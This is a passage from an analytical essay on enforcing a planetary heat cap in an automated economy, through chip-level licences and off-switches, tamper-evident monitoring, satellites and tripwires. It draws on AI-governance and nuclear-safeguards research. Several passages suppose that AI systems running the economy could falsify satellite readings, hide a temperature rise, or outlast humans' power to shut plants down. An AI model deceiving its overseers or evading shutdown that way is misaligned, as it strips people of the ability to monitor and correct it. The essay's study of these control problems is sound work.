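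The complete design is much less advanced. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Inspections, export controls and records kept by cloud companies received the top rating. Off-switches built into chips, flexHEGs and on-chip counting of operations were in the third category, "requires R&D". Ansari found that nobody had manufactured the flexHEG design or the leading off-switch design, or tested either against physical attack. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype of only one part of the flexHEG system, which measures a chip's power use.

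Ansari also argues that a device doesn't have to resist tampering perfectly. Leaving evidence of interference should be enough, because even a government would find it uneconomic to open and alter thousands of chips one at a time. That is reasonable for a treaty between countries that still respond to evidence, but in the production web, robots could alter the chips cheaply.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists other unsolved problems, such as how to protect companies' secrets. It favours designs that engineers can add to existing chips, because the problem grows as manufacturers keep producing chips without any of these mechanisms. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected ones in frontier AI development, counting from when manufacturers start serious work. Power plants often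 run for 30 years or more, so waiting for protected plants to replace them would take much longer, unless the economy grew so fast that the old plants hardly mattered.

The opportunity to install such devices may also be temporary. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the devices to become widely enough used. Work begun in April 2026 would therefore finish between late 2031 and early 2034. Ansari expects the opportunity to end around 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and around 2036 in an optimistic one. After that, so many countries might be able to make advanced chips that no one could require a mechanism in every chip, and developers might be able to train large models on scattered computers over ordinary internet connections. These dates are rough judgements. Scattered training also matters less for a heat cap, because a chip gives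 off the same heat wherever it is, but the spread of manufacturing matters just as much.

Production of some power equipment is similarly concentrated. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, build most of the world's large gas turbines, and China makes more than 80% of solar panels. A few governments could in principle require a limiter in most new turbines and panels. Far too many manufacturers make boilers, furnaces and electric heaters for a few governments to do the same there.

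Money is not the main obstacle to building a prototype. IFP, a think tank in Washington, proposes a three-year public programme of about $30 million to build a flexHEG prototype that works in realistic conditions. It argues that companies are unlikely to build one themselves because none has the right mix of skills and incentives. Petrie and Aarne suggest $10 million to $100 million for a similar effort. Neither budget covers a device for a power plant or factory.

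Location verification is the part closest to ordinary use. A server sends a chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, though a regulator could treat it as a sign that the chip has moved. The method fails if the owner can copy the secret key to another chip. Ansari rates the software version "near-term" and cites an estimate that running it for several years with a few dozen servers would cost less than $1 million.

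In May 2025, US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification on export-controlled chips within 180 days of becoming law. By December 2025, Nvidia had built optional software that lets customers check where their chips are, partly from signal delays, but it doesn't stop a chip from running. The company opposes anything stronger. In August 2025 it argued publicly that chips should have no backdoors or kill switches, shortly after China's internet regulator had summoned it to answer questions about such features in its H20 chip.

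### Engines whose owners did not want the limit

IFP compares flexHEGs to the odometer, which helped the used-car market grow by letting sellers prove how far a car had driven. The comparison also shows that such devices can be tampered with, since the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that more than 450,000 cars a year are sold with false odometer readings. Diesel engines offer a more direct test of built-in limits, because their emission controls protect the public's air but can increase the owner's fuel use, reduce the engine's power or add to repair bills.

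Volkswagen built its diesel cars to evade the legal limit on nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs and help form smog. The cars had working emission controls, but the engine software used signals such as steering, speed and air pressure to detect an official test. It ran the controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. The company sold about 11 million cars with such software worldwide, including nearly 600,000 in the United States, where sales began in 2008.

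Laboratory tests never revealed Volkswagen's deception. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on the road with portable equipment. In 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulators tested them again and found they still emitted too much. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next models.

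In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States, mostly to buy back or repair cars, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in penalties. Two employees went to prison there. But the emissions cheating had lasted about seven years, and it ended because people outside the company measured the exhaust itself and a government was willing to act on the result. Open designs and random inspections, which Petrie and Aarne recommend, would have made the deception harder to hide, but a government would still have had to act on the evidence.

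Some owners of diesel pickup trucks have removed the built-in limits on pollution. In November 2020, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that people had removed emission controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups over the previous decade, about 15% of those originally built with them. Some owners wanted more power or better fuel economy, and others wanted to avoid expensive repairs. They used "delete kits", which combine replacement parts with software that keeps the engine's computer from detecting the missing equipment. The EPA based its estimate mainly on evidence from its cases against companies that made and sold the kits, not on inspections of individual trucks.

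The agency calculated that these 550,000 trucks would emit more than 570,000 extra tons of nitrogen oxides over their lifetimes, equivalent to adding more than 9 million compliant pickups to the roads. The trucks were 15% of the fleet, which implies a fleet of about 3.7 million. On these figures, the tampering raised the fleet's pollution to about three and a half times what it would have been otherwise.

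Tampering with heat caps would do less damage than tampering with emission controls. Emission controls remove nearly all of a pollutant, so an engine without them can emit many times more. A power plant without its heat cap can still release only as much heat as its parts allow, perhaps 20% more after major changes. If 15% of plants did that, total heat would rise by only 3%. The larger danger for heat is therefore new plants built without a cap. A filter that captures a poisonous gas would be as vulnerable to tampering as emission controls are.

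Enforcement against tampering was modest compared with the Volkswagen case. From 2020 to 2023, the EPA made stopping illegal kits a national priority and completed about 170 civil cases with around $55 million in penalties, or roughly $100 for each truck it estimated had been tampered with. It mostly penalized sellers and repair shops, because prosecuting hundreds of thousands of owners would have been impractical.

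Many diesel trucks also have a true interlock. Their exhaust systems need a urea-based fluid to break down nitrogen oxides, and if the fluid runs out or a sensor detects a fault, the software gradually reduces the engine's power. Under earlier EPA guidance, this could eventually slow a truck to about 5 miles an hour. Farmers and truckers complained for years that faulty sensors left them stranded. In August 2025, the EPA told manufacturers to program a much gentler slowdown. That November, President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had gone to prison for disabling emission monitors on trucks. The complaints about faulty sensors were legitimate, but officials could also use the same powers to weaken a good rule when the people it restrains have enough political support.

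## What can tamper-evident monitoring detect, and who must act on it?

A device that only measures and records has some advantages over one that shuts machines down. A faulty monitor doesn't strand a truck or leave a city without heating, so owners have less reason to oppose it. Engineers can also install monitors before anyone has built a reliable tamper-proof enclosure. But someone has to read the record, believe it and then stop the machine.

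### How nuclear inspectors combine weak evidence

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the best-developed tamper-evident monitoring system. Its inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material from power plants and laboratories to weapons. The IAEA reported having 25,600 seals and 1,414 cameras in place at 1,353 facilities and other locations in one recent year. Its inspectors made 2,975 checks in the field and took 516 environmental samples that year.

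The basic method, Nuclear Engineering International explains, is for inspectors to measure the nuclear material themselves and compare the result with the country's records. If a plant extracts 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from spent fuel and can measure that flow to within 1%, up to 80 kilograms a year could go missing without showing up in the accounts. The IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms may be enough for a bomb.

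Seals and cameras help close that gap. An intact seal on a container means that inspectors don't have to measure the contents again. Closing a COBRA seal, for example, randomly cuts some of the optical fibres inside it, leaving a pattern of light that inspectors photograph and compare at their next visit. The IAEA usually pairs it with a metal seal for reliability. Cameras record long operations such as refuelling a reactor, which can take weeks. They preserve what the IAEA calls "continuity of knowledge", and if the recording is interrupted, inspectors may have to measure everything again.

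Dust can reveal nuclear work that a country never declared. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories search the cloths for particles of uranium or plutonium. According to the IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*, several laboratories analyse the samples independently, and the agency doesn't tell them where the samples came from. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at a workshop in Tehran, even though Iran had renovated the building before letting them in. Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges there.

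None of these methods is reliable alone, but a thief has to defeat all of them. If the accounts, seals and cameras each have an even chance of missing a theft, and they fail independently, all three will miss it only one time in eight. The thief also has to make the three records agree. The one-in-eight figure no longer holds if one person or program controls all three methods, because a single dishonest controller can corrupt them all.

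In the system's worst failure, Iraq bypassed the monitoring. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraq worked on enriching uranium in undeclared buildings at the same site. The seals and cameras on the declared material worked properly. Many countries have since accepted an "additional protocol" that lets inspectors visit more places, but the protocol still depends on each country's consent.

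Finding enough inspectors would also be a problem for a protection covering the whole economy. The IAEA regularly sends out about 275 inspectors, roughly one for every five facilities. At that ratio, 400,000 capped power plants would need about 80,000 inspectors.

### How much a seal is worth

Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested seals by trying to defeat them. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reported on 198 seals that the team hadn't covered before and gave new results for earlier ones. The team defeated every seal quickly with simple methods available to almost anyone. Price was a poor guide to quality, and high-tech seals were no harder to defeat than many low-tech ones. A small change to a seal or how people used it would often have helped a great deal, but users almost never made one. By the time *Nuclear safeguards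 and security* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2005) appeared, the team had studied hundreds of seals, including at least 20 in nuclear use somewhere in the world, with the same result.

Skilled testers in their own laboratory have more time than a thief in a guarded warehouse, who may also have to deal with a camera. The team's list of myths about seals, which the logistics magazine DC Velocity reprinted, includes both the belief that a tamper-proof seal exists and the belief that seals have no value because people can defeat them all.

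Johnston and colleagues think treaty monitoring is much harder than ordinary security. A company guarding its warehouse faces a few thieves, usually with limited means. Under a treaty, the potential cheat is a country that owns the monitored building and has it to itself most of the time. Sometimes its staff attach the seals while inspectors watch. A heat cap in an automated economy would put inspectors in the same position, except that the owner might also be more capable than they are.

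The team also proposed "anti-evidence" seals, which hold a secret code from the start and erase it when someone opens them. An intruder who never knew the code can't restore it. An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of an intrusion until the next inspection, which gives the intruder time to hide it. The parts for one working prototype of the new seal cost less than $8. For shipments, the team suggested a device that regularly sends a coded "all OK" message and stops after an intrusion, so blocking the signal also raises the alarm. Both ideas depend on keeping the code secret and on someone noticing when it is missing.

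### Monitoring agreements about AI

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose a similar design, with six layers of monitoring for clusters of thousands of AI chips. One layer uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices that intercept data passing between chips or measure physical properties such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues argue that each complete layer could verify compliance alone, and that using several together would compensate for weaknesses in each.

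The layers that rely on people need the least preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until engineers solve several problems, including how to design tamper-proof enclosures for servers.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give rough time estimates that assume governments worldwide act with the urgency the United States showed after the September 11 attacks. They rate a mechanism's feasibility "high" if no major technical obstacle remains, "medium" if fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year, and "low" if the engineering or the politics is very difficult. A register of each AI chip's owner and location rates "high" and would take less than a year. Inspectors could start counting chips in declared data centres immediately. A sealed device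 attached to existing chips would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Secure location reporting built into the chips was at least two years away as of November 2024.

These studies accept tamper evidence on the assumption that someone will respond to it. Scher and Thiergart say that tamper-evident chips must be paired with enforcement. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, assume that countries can deter any attack they can detect, because they can retaliate. They also note that engineers can check a chip's logic by formal proof much more easily than they can check a physical enclosure, so their plan adds cameras and foreign observers in the factories and random tests of finished devices. If inspectors test one device in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of picking at least one of 1,000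 compromised devices.

Random testing works better for a heat cap than for AI. Aarne and Petrie note that a thief may need to compromise only one device to steal a powerful AI model, and inspectors would probably miss that device. One power plant without a working cap would hardly affect the planet's temperature, but sampling would easily detect thousands of such plants.

The layers of monitoring that rely on people would work less well, because a firm that has automated its managers and engineers has no staff to interview and no potential whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements, which could partly replace human conscience. They think this is probably feasible for 2024's systems after a few years of research, but perhaps extremely difficult for more capable ones.

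### Monitors at the plant and monitors of the planet

A monitor at a power plant shows which plant is polluting, but the polluter controls everything around the monitor. The polluter can't reach a satellite or a measuring station on a remote mountain. These instruments also pick up emissions from plants that have no monitor, so they can help detect bypassing as well as tampering. But their measurements often don't show which plant is responsible.

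In July 2014 China tightened its limit on sulphur dioxide in coal plants' exhaust from 400 milligrams per cubic metre to 200 in most areas, and to 50 in the most polluted and populous ones. The plants already had automatic monitors that published readings every hour. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared those readings with NASA satellite measurements around 35 relatively isolated plants.

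Where the limit was 200, the plants' monitors recorded a fall of 32.5% and the satellite data a fall of 20.8%. Where the limit was 50, the monitors recorded a fall of 51%, but the satellite data showed almost no change. The figures needn't match exactly, because a satellite also measures sulphur dioxide from other sources nearby, but a reduction that large should have been visible in the satellite data. The mismatch suggests that some plants under the strictest limit misreported their emissions, but it doesn't prove it. Few plants were isolated enough for the comparison, and the monitors in the strict regions showed plants exceeding the new limit about half the time, which is odd if every plant was falsifying its readings.

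Official figures can also be accurate. In *Satellite NO2 retrievals suggest China has exceeded its NOx reduction goals*, de Foy, Lu and Streets (2016) found good agreement between satellite measurements and China's inventories of nitrogen oxides. The danger of inaccurate figures seems greatest where a limit is expensive to meet, as a heat cap would be for a fast-growing economy.

### The return of CFC-11

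Planetary monitoring had its clearest success with CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas that factories once used to make insulating foam. Countries agreed under the Montreal Protocol to end its production by 2010. Old foam in buildings and refrigerators still leaks the gas, but the leaks should shrink every year.

In May 2018, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the decline of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had slowed by about half after 2012. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by half, which pointed to a northern source. They estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000, though countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Changes in the upper atmosphere might have explained up to half of the apparent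 rise. NOAA (2018), the US agency that runs many of the measuring stations, considered leaks from old foam an unlikely explanation because they would have had to double in a decade.

The remote stations couldn't locate the source precisely. A year later, Rigby, Park and colleagues traced 7,000 tonnes of the annual increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei (*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, 2019). They used computer models of the wind and frequent measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, which receive polluted air from the Chinese mainland. The 7,000 tonnes made up at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. By 2021 scientists still had not located the rest, because too few stations measure the gas near possible sources.

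Emissions then fell quickly, as figures from NOAA (2021) show.

| Period | Global emissions (tonnes a year) | Eastern China (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 ± 10,000 | 7,200 ± 1,500 |
| 2014–2017 | 70,000 ± 10,000 | 15,000 ± 4,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 ± 10,000 | 5,000 ± 1,000 |

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (2021), think stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the decline. But China's inspections in late 2018 and 2019 uncovered only small amounts of illegal production. Park, Prinn and Rigby, in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021), found that emissions of two related chemicals started to fall one to two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017 and 2018. Some factories may therefore have stopped before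 the discovery became public.

Montzka and colleagues (2021) estimate that the illegal production left an extra 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in products, mostly foam, which will keep leaking the gas for years. Even so, the total damage to the ozone layer should be small if production has stopped.

CFC-11 emissions were unusually easy to detect because the gas has no significant natural source and stations had measured it since the 1970s. Scientists are slower to notice a substance they aren't looking for. In 2014, a team led by the University of East Anglia reported four ozone-depleting gases that nobody had previously detected in the atmosphere, although industry had already released more than 74,000 tonnes of them.

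Hidden carbon dioxide emissions are hard to detect because nature emits and absorbs so much of the gas. Instruments measure its concentration to about a tenth of a part per million. But a tenth of humanity's emissions adds only about a quarter of a part per million a year, and natural variation between years is often larger. An economy could therefore hide a tenth of its emissions for a few years, but not a doubling of them.

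### Can waste heat hide from orbit?

An owner can't destroy waste heat, only delay it or spread it out.

Thermal cameras on satellites already detect volcanoes and the warm water that power plants discharge. A large plant that released 2,000 megawatts of heat over one square kilometre would emit 2,000 watts per square metre, ten times the average sunlight at a good solar site. Spread over 1,000 square kilometres, that heat would be only 2 watts per square metre, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of weather. Cooling towers also make heat less visible at the ground, because much of it rises as water vapour. Single plants could therefore escape notice, but many of them together would still warm the planet.

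The total is hard to measure. NASA's CERES instruments measure the sunlight Earth reflects and the infrared radiation it emits. They track changes well, but their absolute readings are uncertain by a few watts per square metre. Humanity's present heat output averages only 0.04 watts per square metre, and even the 1% mark, 1,200 terawatts, would average 2.4. Scientists correct the satellite readings using the rate of ocean warming, which they calculate from temperatures recorded by thousands of floats.

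The same two sets of instruments could in principle reveal hidden heat. If H is the rate at which the oceans, land, air and ice gain heat, and N is the sunlight Earth absorbs minus the infrared it gives off, then waste heat is roughly

Q = H − N

because machines add heat that never arrived as sunlight. (Heat from Earth's interior also contributes, but it is small and steady.) The correction to the satellite readings hides any waste heat that was already there, but a later increase would show. If one year's comparison is accurate to half a watt per square metre, a plausible figure for current instruments, it could reveal an increase of about 250 terawatts. An economy that doubled every year would pass from there to the 1% mark in little more than two years.

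This formula wouldn't count the extra heat that dark solar panels absorb, because that heat arrives as sunlight. Cameras could find the panels, since a solar economy large enough for this heat to matter would cover an area the size of a continent.

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000), nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas proposed using heat to detect microscopic machines that would copy themselves by consuming living matter. He assumed they would release about 100 megajoules for each kilogram they processed. Machines slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4 degrees would then need around 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster ones would run hotter, so people could detect them sooner. He recommended that satellites in geostationary orbit monitor Earth's whole surface continuously in infrared, and that investigators check any hot spot that developed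 quickly.

Freitas's reasoning about heat also applies to ordinary factories, but his alarm would work less well for them. Nobody has a legitimate reason to let machines consume a forest, so an unexplained hot spot would be suspicious. A growing economy produces thousands of new hot spots that people want, and most of its heat would be visible and legal until the total became dangerous. Freitas also wrote that stopping the machines would depend on people being ready to act, and he recommended research into defences alongside the satellites.

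### Who responds?

The first public report came about five years after CFC-11 emissions began to rise, and scientists took another year to trace the source to eastern China. An industry that doubled every year would grow 32-fold in five years and 64-fold in six. A 64-fold increase in humanity's present energy use would bring it to the 1% mark.

CFC-11 emissions rose by about a quarter and then levelled off, so scientists needed several years of data to rule out natural causes. Heat that doubled every year would stand out from natural variation sooner. But investigators would still have to find the source and persuade a government to act, and the amount of equipment to shut down would double every year until they did.

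In the CFC-11 case, China's government could be persuaded to inspect its factories, and foam makers could switch to other chemicals. North Korea shows what can happen when a violator refuses to cooperate. In 1992 the IAEA's analysis of samples contradicted the country's account of how much plutonium it had separated, and North Korea refused the inspection that the agency then asked for. A deal in 1994 froze the plutonium programme for eight years, but the country later expelled the inspectors and tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after the IAEA had detected the discrepancy.

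A violator can also remove the monitors. In June 2022 Iran took down 27 of the IAEA's cameras. Inspectors could tell from the removal that something was wrong, but they had no power to put the cameras back.

Satellites are harder for a factory owner to remove, but they need people to pay for them, replace them and check their calibration. That work already depends on political support. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed eliminating the NOAA research office whose laboratory helped discover the CFC-11 emissions. If AIs did most of the work, they would probably also build the satellites, correct the readings and write the reports. They could then use the software to hide a temperature rise without touching an instrument. The accounts, seals and cameras would also no longer be independent of one another.

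People might be able to detect false official figures by keeping some checks of their own. They could copy the IAEA's practice of sending samples to laboratories without saying where the samples came from, and mix in readings whose true values they already knew. They could also maintain simple thermometers and a few measuring stations that no AI-run company supplied.

Acting on what monitoring detects would still require the power to close a plant. In Critch's production web scenario, people have lost that power by the time they agree on the danger. Better monitoring would help in that case only if the warning came while people could still shut plants down.

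## What would tripwires and dead-man switches shut down?

With monitoring alone, people must decide whether to close a plant when the time comes, and they may hesitate or lack the power to do it. Tripwires and dead-man switches let them make that decision in advance. But the designers still have to choose what will stop, which is difficult because people depend on much of the same equipment as an automated economy.

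### A permission that runs out

An owner can defeat an ordinary remote off-switch by blocking its signal. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. With an expiring licence, the chip instead stops unless a new permission arrives.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described an early version. Each data-centre chip would contain a security module that blocked it from running without a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. If smugglers took chips abroad, the regulator could stop renewing their licences. CNAS says that some commercial hardware already works this way, but that manufacturers don't usually design it to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical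 access to the chip. It expects tamper-evident chips to be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally, and tamper-proof chips to follow.

Petrie's design does not rely on a single module. It spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip and gives each one control of a simple but essential operation, such as sending data left or right. Each block goes through four steps:

1. Request: the block generates a random 128-bit number, and the chip's owner passes it to the authoriser.
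2. Signature: the authoriser signs that number with a private key, which turns it into a licence.
3. Check: the block verifies the signature with a public key wired into its circuits and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
4. Lapse: each operation uses up one unit of the allowance, and at zero the block stops working.

The allowance also starts at zero whenever someone switches the chip on. An owner can't reuse an old licence, because each licence matches only one random number. A thief can't extract the signing key from the chip, because the authoriser keeps it elsewhere. Ten thousand of the blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100.

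Petrie mainly considers an attacker with about $1 billion who works in secret and wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. In a more ambitious version, the attacker is a government that has the chips and works openly. With 10,000 blocks on each of 10,000 chips, either attacker would have to disable most of 100 million circuits without damaging the logic beside them. Some blocks could use different cryptography, or none, so that one mathematical discovery would not unlock them all.

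The same counter could enforce a heat cap if a sealed controller counted megawatt-hours of heat instead of operations. A plant running at its 3,000-megawatt cap would use 72,000 megawatt-hours a day. If the authoriser never signed for more than the world's total allowance, the licensed plants together could not exceed it.

A longer licence allows for longer interruptions but delays the shutdown. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that engineers have time to restore a broken connection or deliver new licences on a storage device. An economy that doubles every year would grow by about 6% during a 30-day licence. In Critch's fastest scenario, where factories build more factories in six hours, a one-week licence leaves time for 28 doublings.

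Permissions also expire by mistake. In December 2018 a digital certificate expired in Ericsson software that British mobile networks used, and about 30 million people lost mobile data for most of a day.

### Cutting off part of a grid

Electricity grids have used tripwires for decades. When demand exceeds supply, the grid's frequency falls, and if it falls too far, power plants disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. Automatic relays therefore cut off groups of customers when the frequency falls to set levels. In early 2021, the first relays to act in Texas were set to cut off 5% of demand if the frequency fell from its normal 60 hertz to 59.3 hertz.

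During a freeze in February 2021, the frequency fell almost exactly that far before operators stopped the decline by ordering blackouts themselves. The blackouts prevented a collapse of the whole grid, but more than 4.5 million homes lost power in freezing weather, some of them for days. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. The blackouts also cut power to some equipment that supplied gas to power plants, which deepened the shortage.

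In June 2025, Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (SB 6), which makes it easier to cut off data centres and other large users. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* reports that the law is nicknamed the "kill switch". Before connecting a new customer, utilities must install any equipment needed to reduce its power during an emergency. This rule covers customers of any size that connect after 31 December 2025 and take power directly from high-voltage transmission lines, except critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities.

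The law's 75-megawatt threshold applies to other provisions. Customers above it must meet special connection standards, although regulators may lower the threshold for those standards. If a data centre has enough backup generation, the standards let the grid operator, ERCOT, order it to either use its generators or reduce its demand. ERCOT must also run a voluntary programme that pays users of at least 75 megawatts to use less power, with at least 24 hours' notice.

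Regulators have since applied similar conditions to a data centre next to a wind farm. According to the law firm White & Case, the data centre must disconnect completely from the grid when ERCOT tells it to during a transmission emergency. ERCOT should give at least 60 minutes' notice "when practicable". Wilden (2026), in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*, describes the regulators' order as a possible template for later projects.

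But a sudden disconnection can destabilise a grid. In July 2024, after a fault on a power line in northern Virginia, about 60 data centres switched to backup power almost at once, which removed 1,500 megawatts of demand. *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* (Webb, 2026) reports that Texas adopted rules in July 2026 to keep data centres connected through brief disturbances and so avoid cascading outages. A tripwire that enforced a heat cap would therefore have to disconnect large users in stages.

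Texas also gives data centres a reason to accept such control. Under a 2026 process called Batch Zero, ERCOT calculates how much power each new user can always draw. Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework* (2026) explains that some users can draw more if they agree to follow ERCOT's instructions, including orders to cut back. Under a heat cap, plants with working devices could similarly get better access to the grid.

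### What a reactor needs after it stops

A nuclear reactor's shutdown system stops the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat from radioactive decay. A reactor that was producing 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 200 just after shutdown and about 15 a day later. At Fukushima in March 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. A tsunami then disabled most of the backup power for cooling, and three cores melted.

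A habitability protection that stopped every power plant on a grid at once could create the same danger. Reactors would have to rely on emergency diesel generators, and American nuclear plants typically store about a week's fuel for them. A safer device would leave enough power plants running to cool the reactors and restart the grid. It would also need to keep water systems, hospitals and food storage running, so it could not shut down everything that produced heat.

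### How often would the devices be wrong?

If 10,000 power plants each had one heat sensor, and each sensor gave a false high reading once in 1,000 years on average, there would be ten false trips a year.

Now suppose that each plant has three sensors and stops only when two read above the limit. A false trip would require a second sensor to fail before engineers repaired the first. Any of the three can fail first, and either of the other two can fail during the repair. If λ is the failure rate of one sensor and τ is the repair time, the rate of false trips at each plant is approximately

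3λ × 2λτ = 6λ²τ

If λ is 1/1,000 a year and τ is one day, or 1/365 of a year, each plant would have 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ false trips a year. All 10,000 plants together would have one false trip in about 6,000 years.

| Arrangement at each of 10,000 plants | False trips across all plants |
|---|---|
| One sensor | 10 a year |
| Three sensors, two must agree, one-day repairs | 1 in 6,000 years |
| The same, with 30-day repairs | 1 in 200 years |
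| One-day repairs, but 1% of failures affect all three sensors | 1 in 10 years |

The 6,000-year figure assumes that failures are independent, and the last row shows how easily a shared cause can invalidate it. At the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey, either of two identical circuit breakers could have shut the reactor down. In February 1983 both failed to open automatically, twice in four days, and operators had to stop the reactor by hand. Investigators blamed poor maintenance of the same part in both breakers. The breakers failed to stop the reactor when they should have, but bad maintenance or a software error can just as easily make several sensors give a false alarm together.

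A fault that affected every plant would be much worse. If one software error stopped all 10,000 plants once in 1,000 years, the average would be ten false trips a year, the same as with single sensors. But a country can manage more easily when ten plants stop at different times in a year than when all its plants stop on the same day.

One plant's shutdown can also cause others. On 28 April 2025, protective devices disconnected power plants in Spain because the voltage was rising. Each loss pushed the voltage higher and caused more disconnections, until mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Restoring the grid took until the following morning. Designers could use sensors and software from different makers, as flexHEG's designers suggest for chips, but shutdowns could still spread through the grid that the plants share.

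### Threats to destroy infrastructure

The devices described so far prevent harm by stopping equipment. A deterrent is supposed to work by making people afraid of what it will do, so it has failed if anyone has to use it.

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described an extreme tripwire in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). His imaginary "doomsday machine" would connect a computer to sensors across the United States and destroy all human life if five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, hard to set off by accident and controllable. The machine nearly met the first five criteria, but he rejected it because it was not controllable. Nobody could intervene if deterrence failed or the machine went off by mistake.

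Yet giving up control can make a threat more believable. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling considered threats that would also hurt the person who carried them out. An opponent has reason to doubt such a threat, because that person would prefer to back down when the time came. Giving up the option to back down can remove this doubt, as long as the opponent learns about it early enough to change course.

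The Soviet Union built a less extreme system called Perimeter. Most of what the public knows about it comes from former Soviet officers, especially Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on it, and from researchers and journalists who interviewed them. By their account, it entered service in 1985, and the leadership could activate it in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and communication links to the leadership failed, a small crew in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. Yarynich said that the Soviet Union considered but rejected a fully automatic version. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but outsiders can't verify how it works today or how much its crew decides.

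The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so it could hardly have deterred the United States in the way Schelling described. Yarynich argued that it was meant to let Soviet leaders wait after an uncertain warning instead of launching immediately, because they could trust that retaliation would still be possible later. Like Perimeter, a habitability protection could require several kinds of evidence and a human decision before any drastic step. That would reduce false alarms, but it would bring back the dependence on people that embedded enforcement is meant to remove.

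Suppose people threaten to destroy power plants if AIs exceed a heat cap. If the AIs would gain G from exceeding it, would lose L in the destruction, and believe the threat with probability p, it deters them only when

pL > G

If people also need those plants to pump water and make fertiliser, the AIs can reasonably expect people to back down, so p is low. Automating the destruction raises p, but every false alarm would then destroy plants that people need. If a false alarm would kill a billion people and occurred only once in 6,000 years, the average would be about 170,000 deaths a year.

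A threat to pause equipment is more credible than a threat to destroy it, because people can recover from a pause. The threat to pause is even more credible if people have stored food and can run farms and water systems without the paused equipment. People might also carry out a more destructive threat when they had nothing left to lose, such as when the air was about to become unbreathable, but by then shutting down the economy might save very few of them.

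Deterrence also requires someone who can respond to the threat. In the production web, no one decides how much heat the whole economy releases. If 10,000 similar firms all lose power when the total passes a limit, a firm that builds another plant keeps all the profit but adds only slightly to the risk of a shutdown. Cutting off only the firms that exceed their own allowances would give them a much stronger reason to stop and would do less harm to everyone else.

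### Who should hold the keys?

Any shutdown system can have the wrong threshold. In August 2019, the sudden loss of several generators pushed the frequency of Britain's grid down to 48.8 hertz, against a normal 50. Software on some commuter trains shut them down when the frequency fell below 49 hertz. Homes that lost electricity had it back within about 45 minutes, but some of the trains couldn't restart until a technician arrived. Designers can reduce this risk by testing thresholds and using several steps, such as a warning, then a ban on new plants, then a gradual shutdown.

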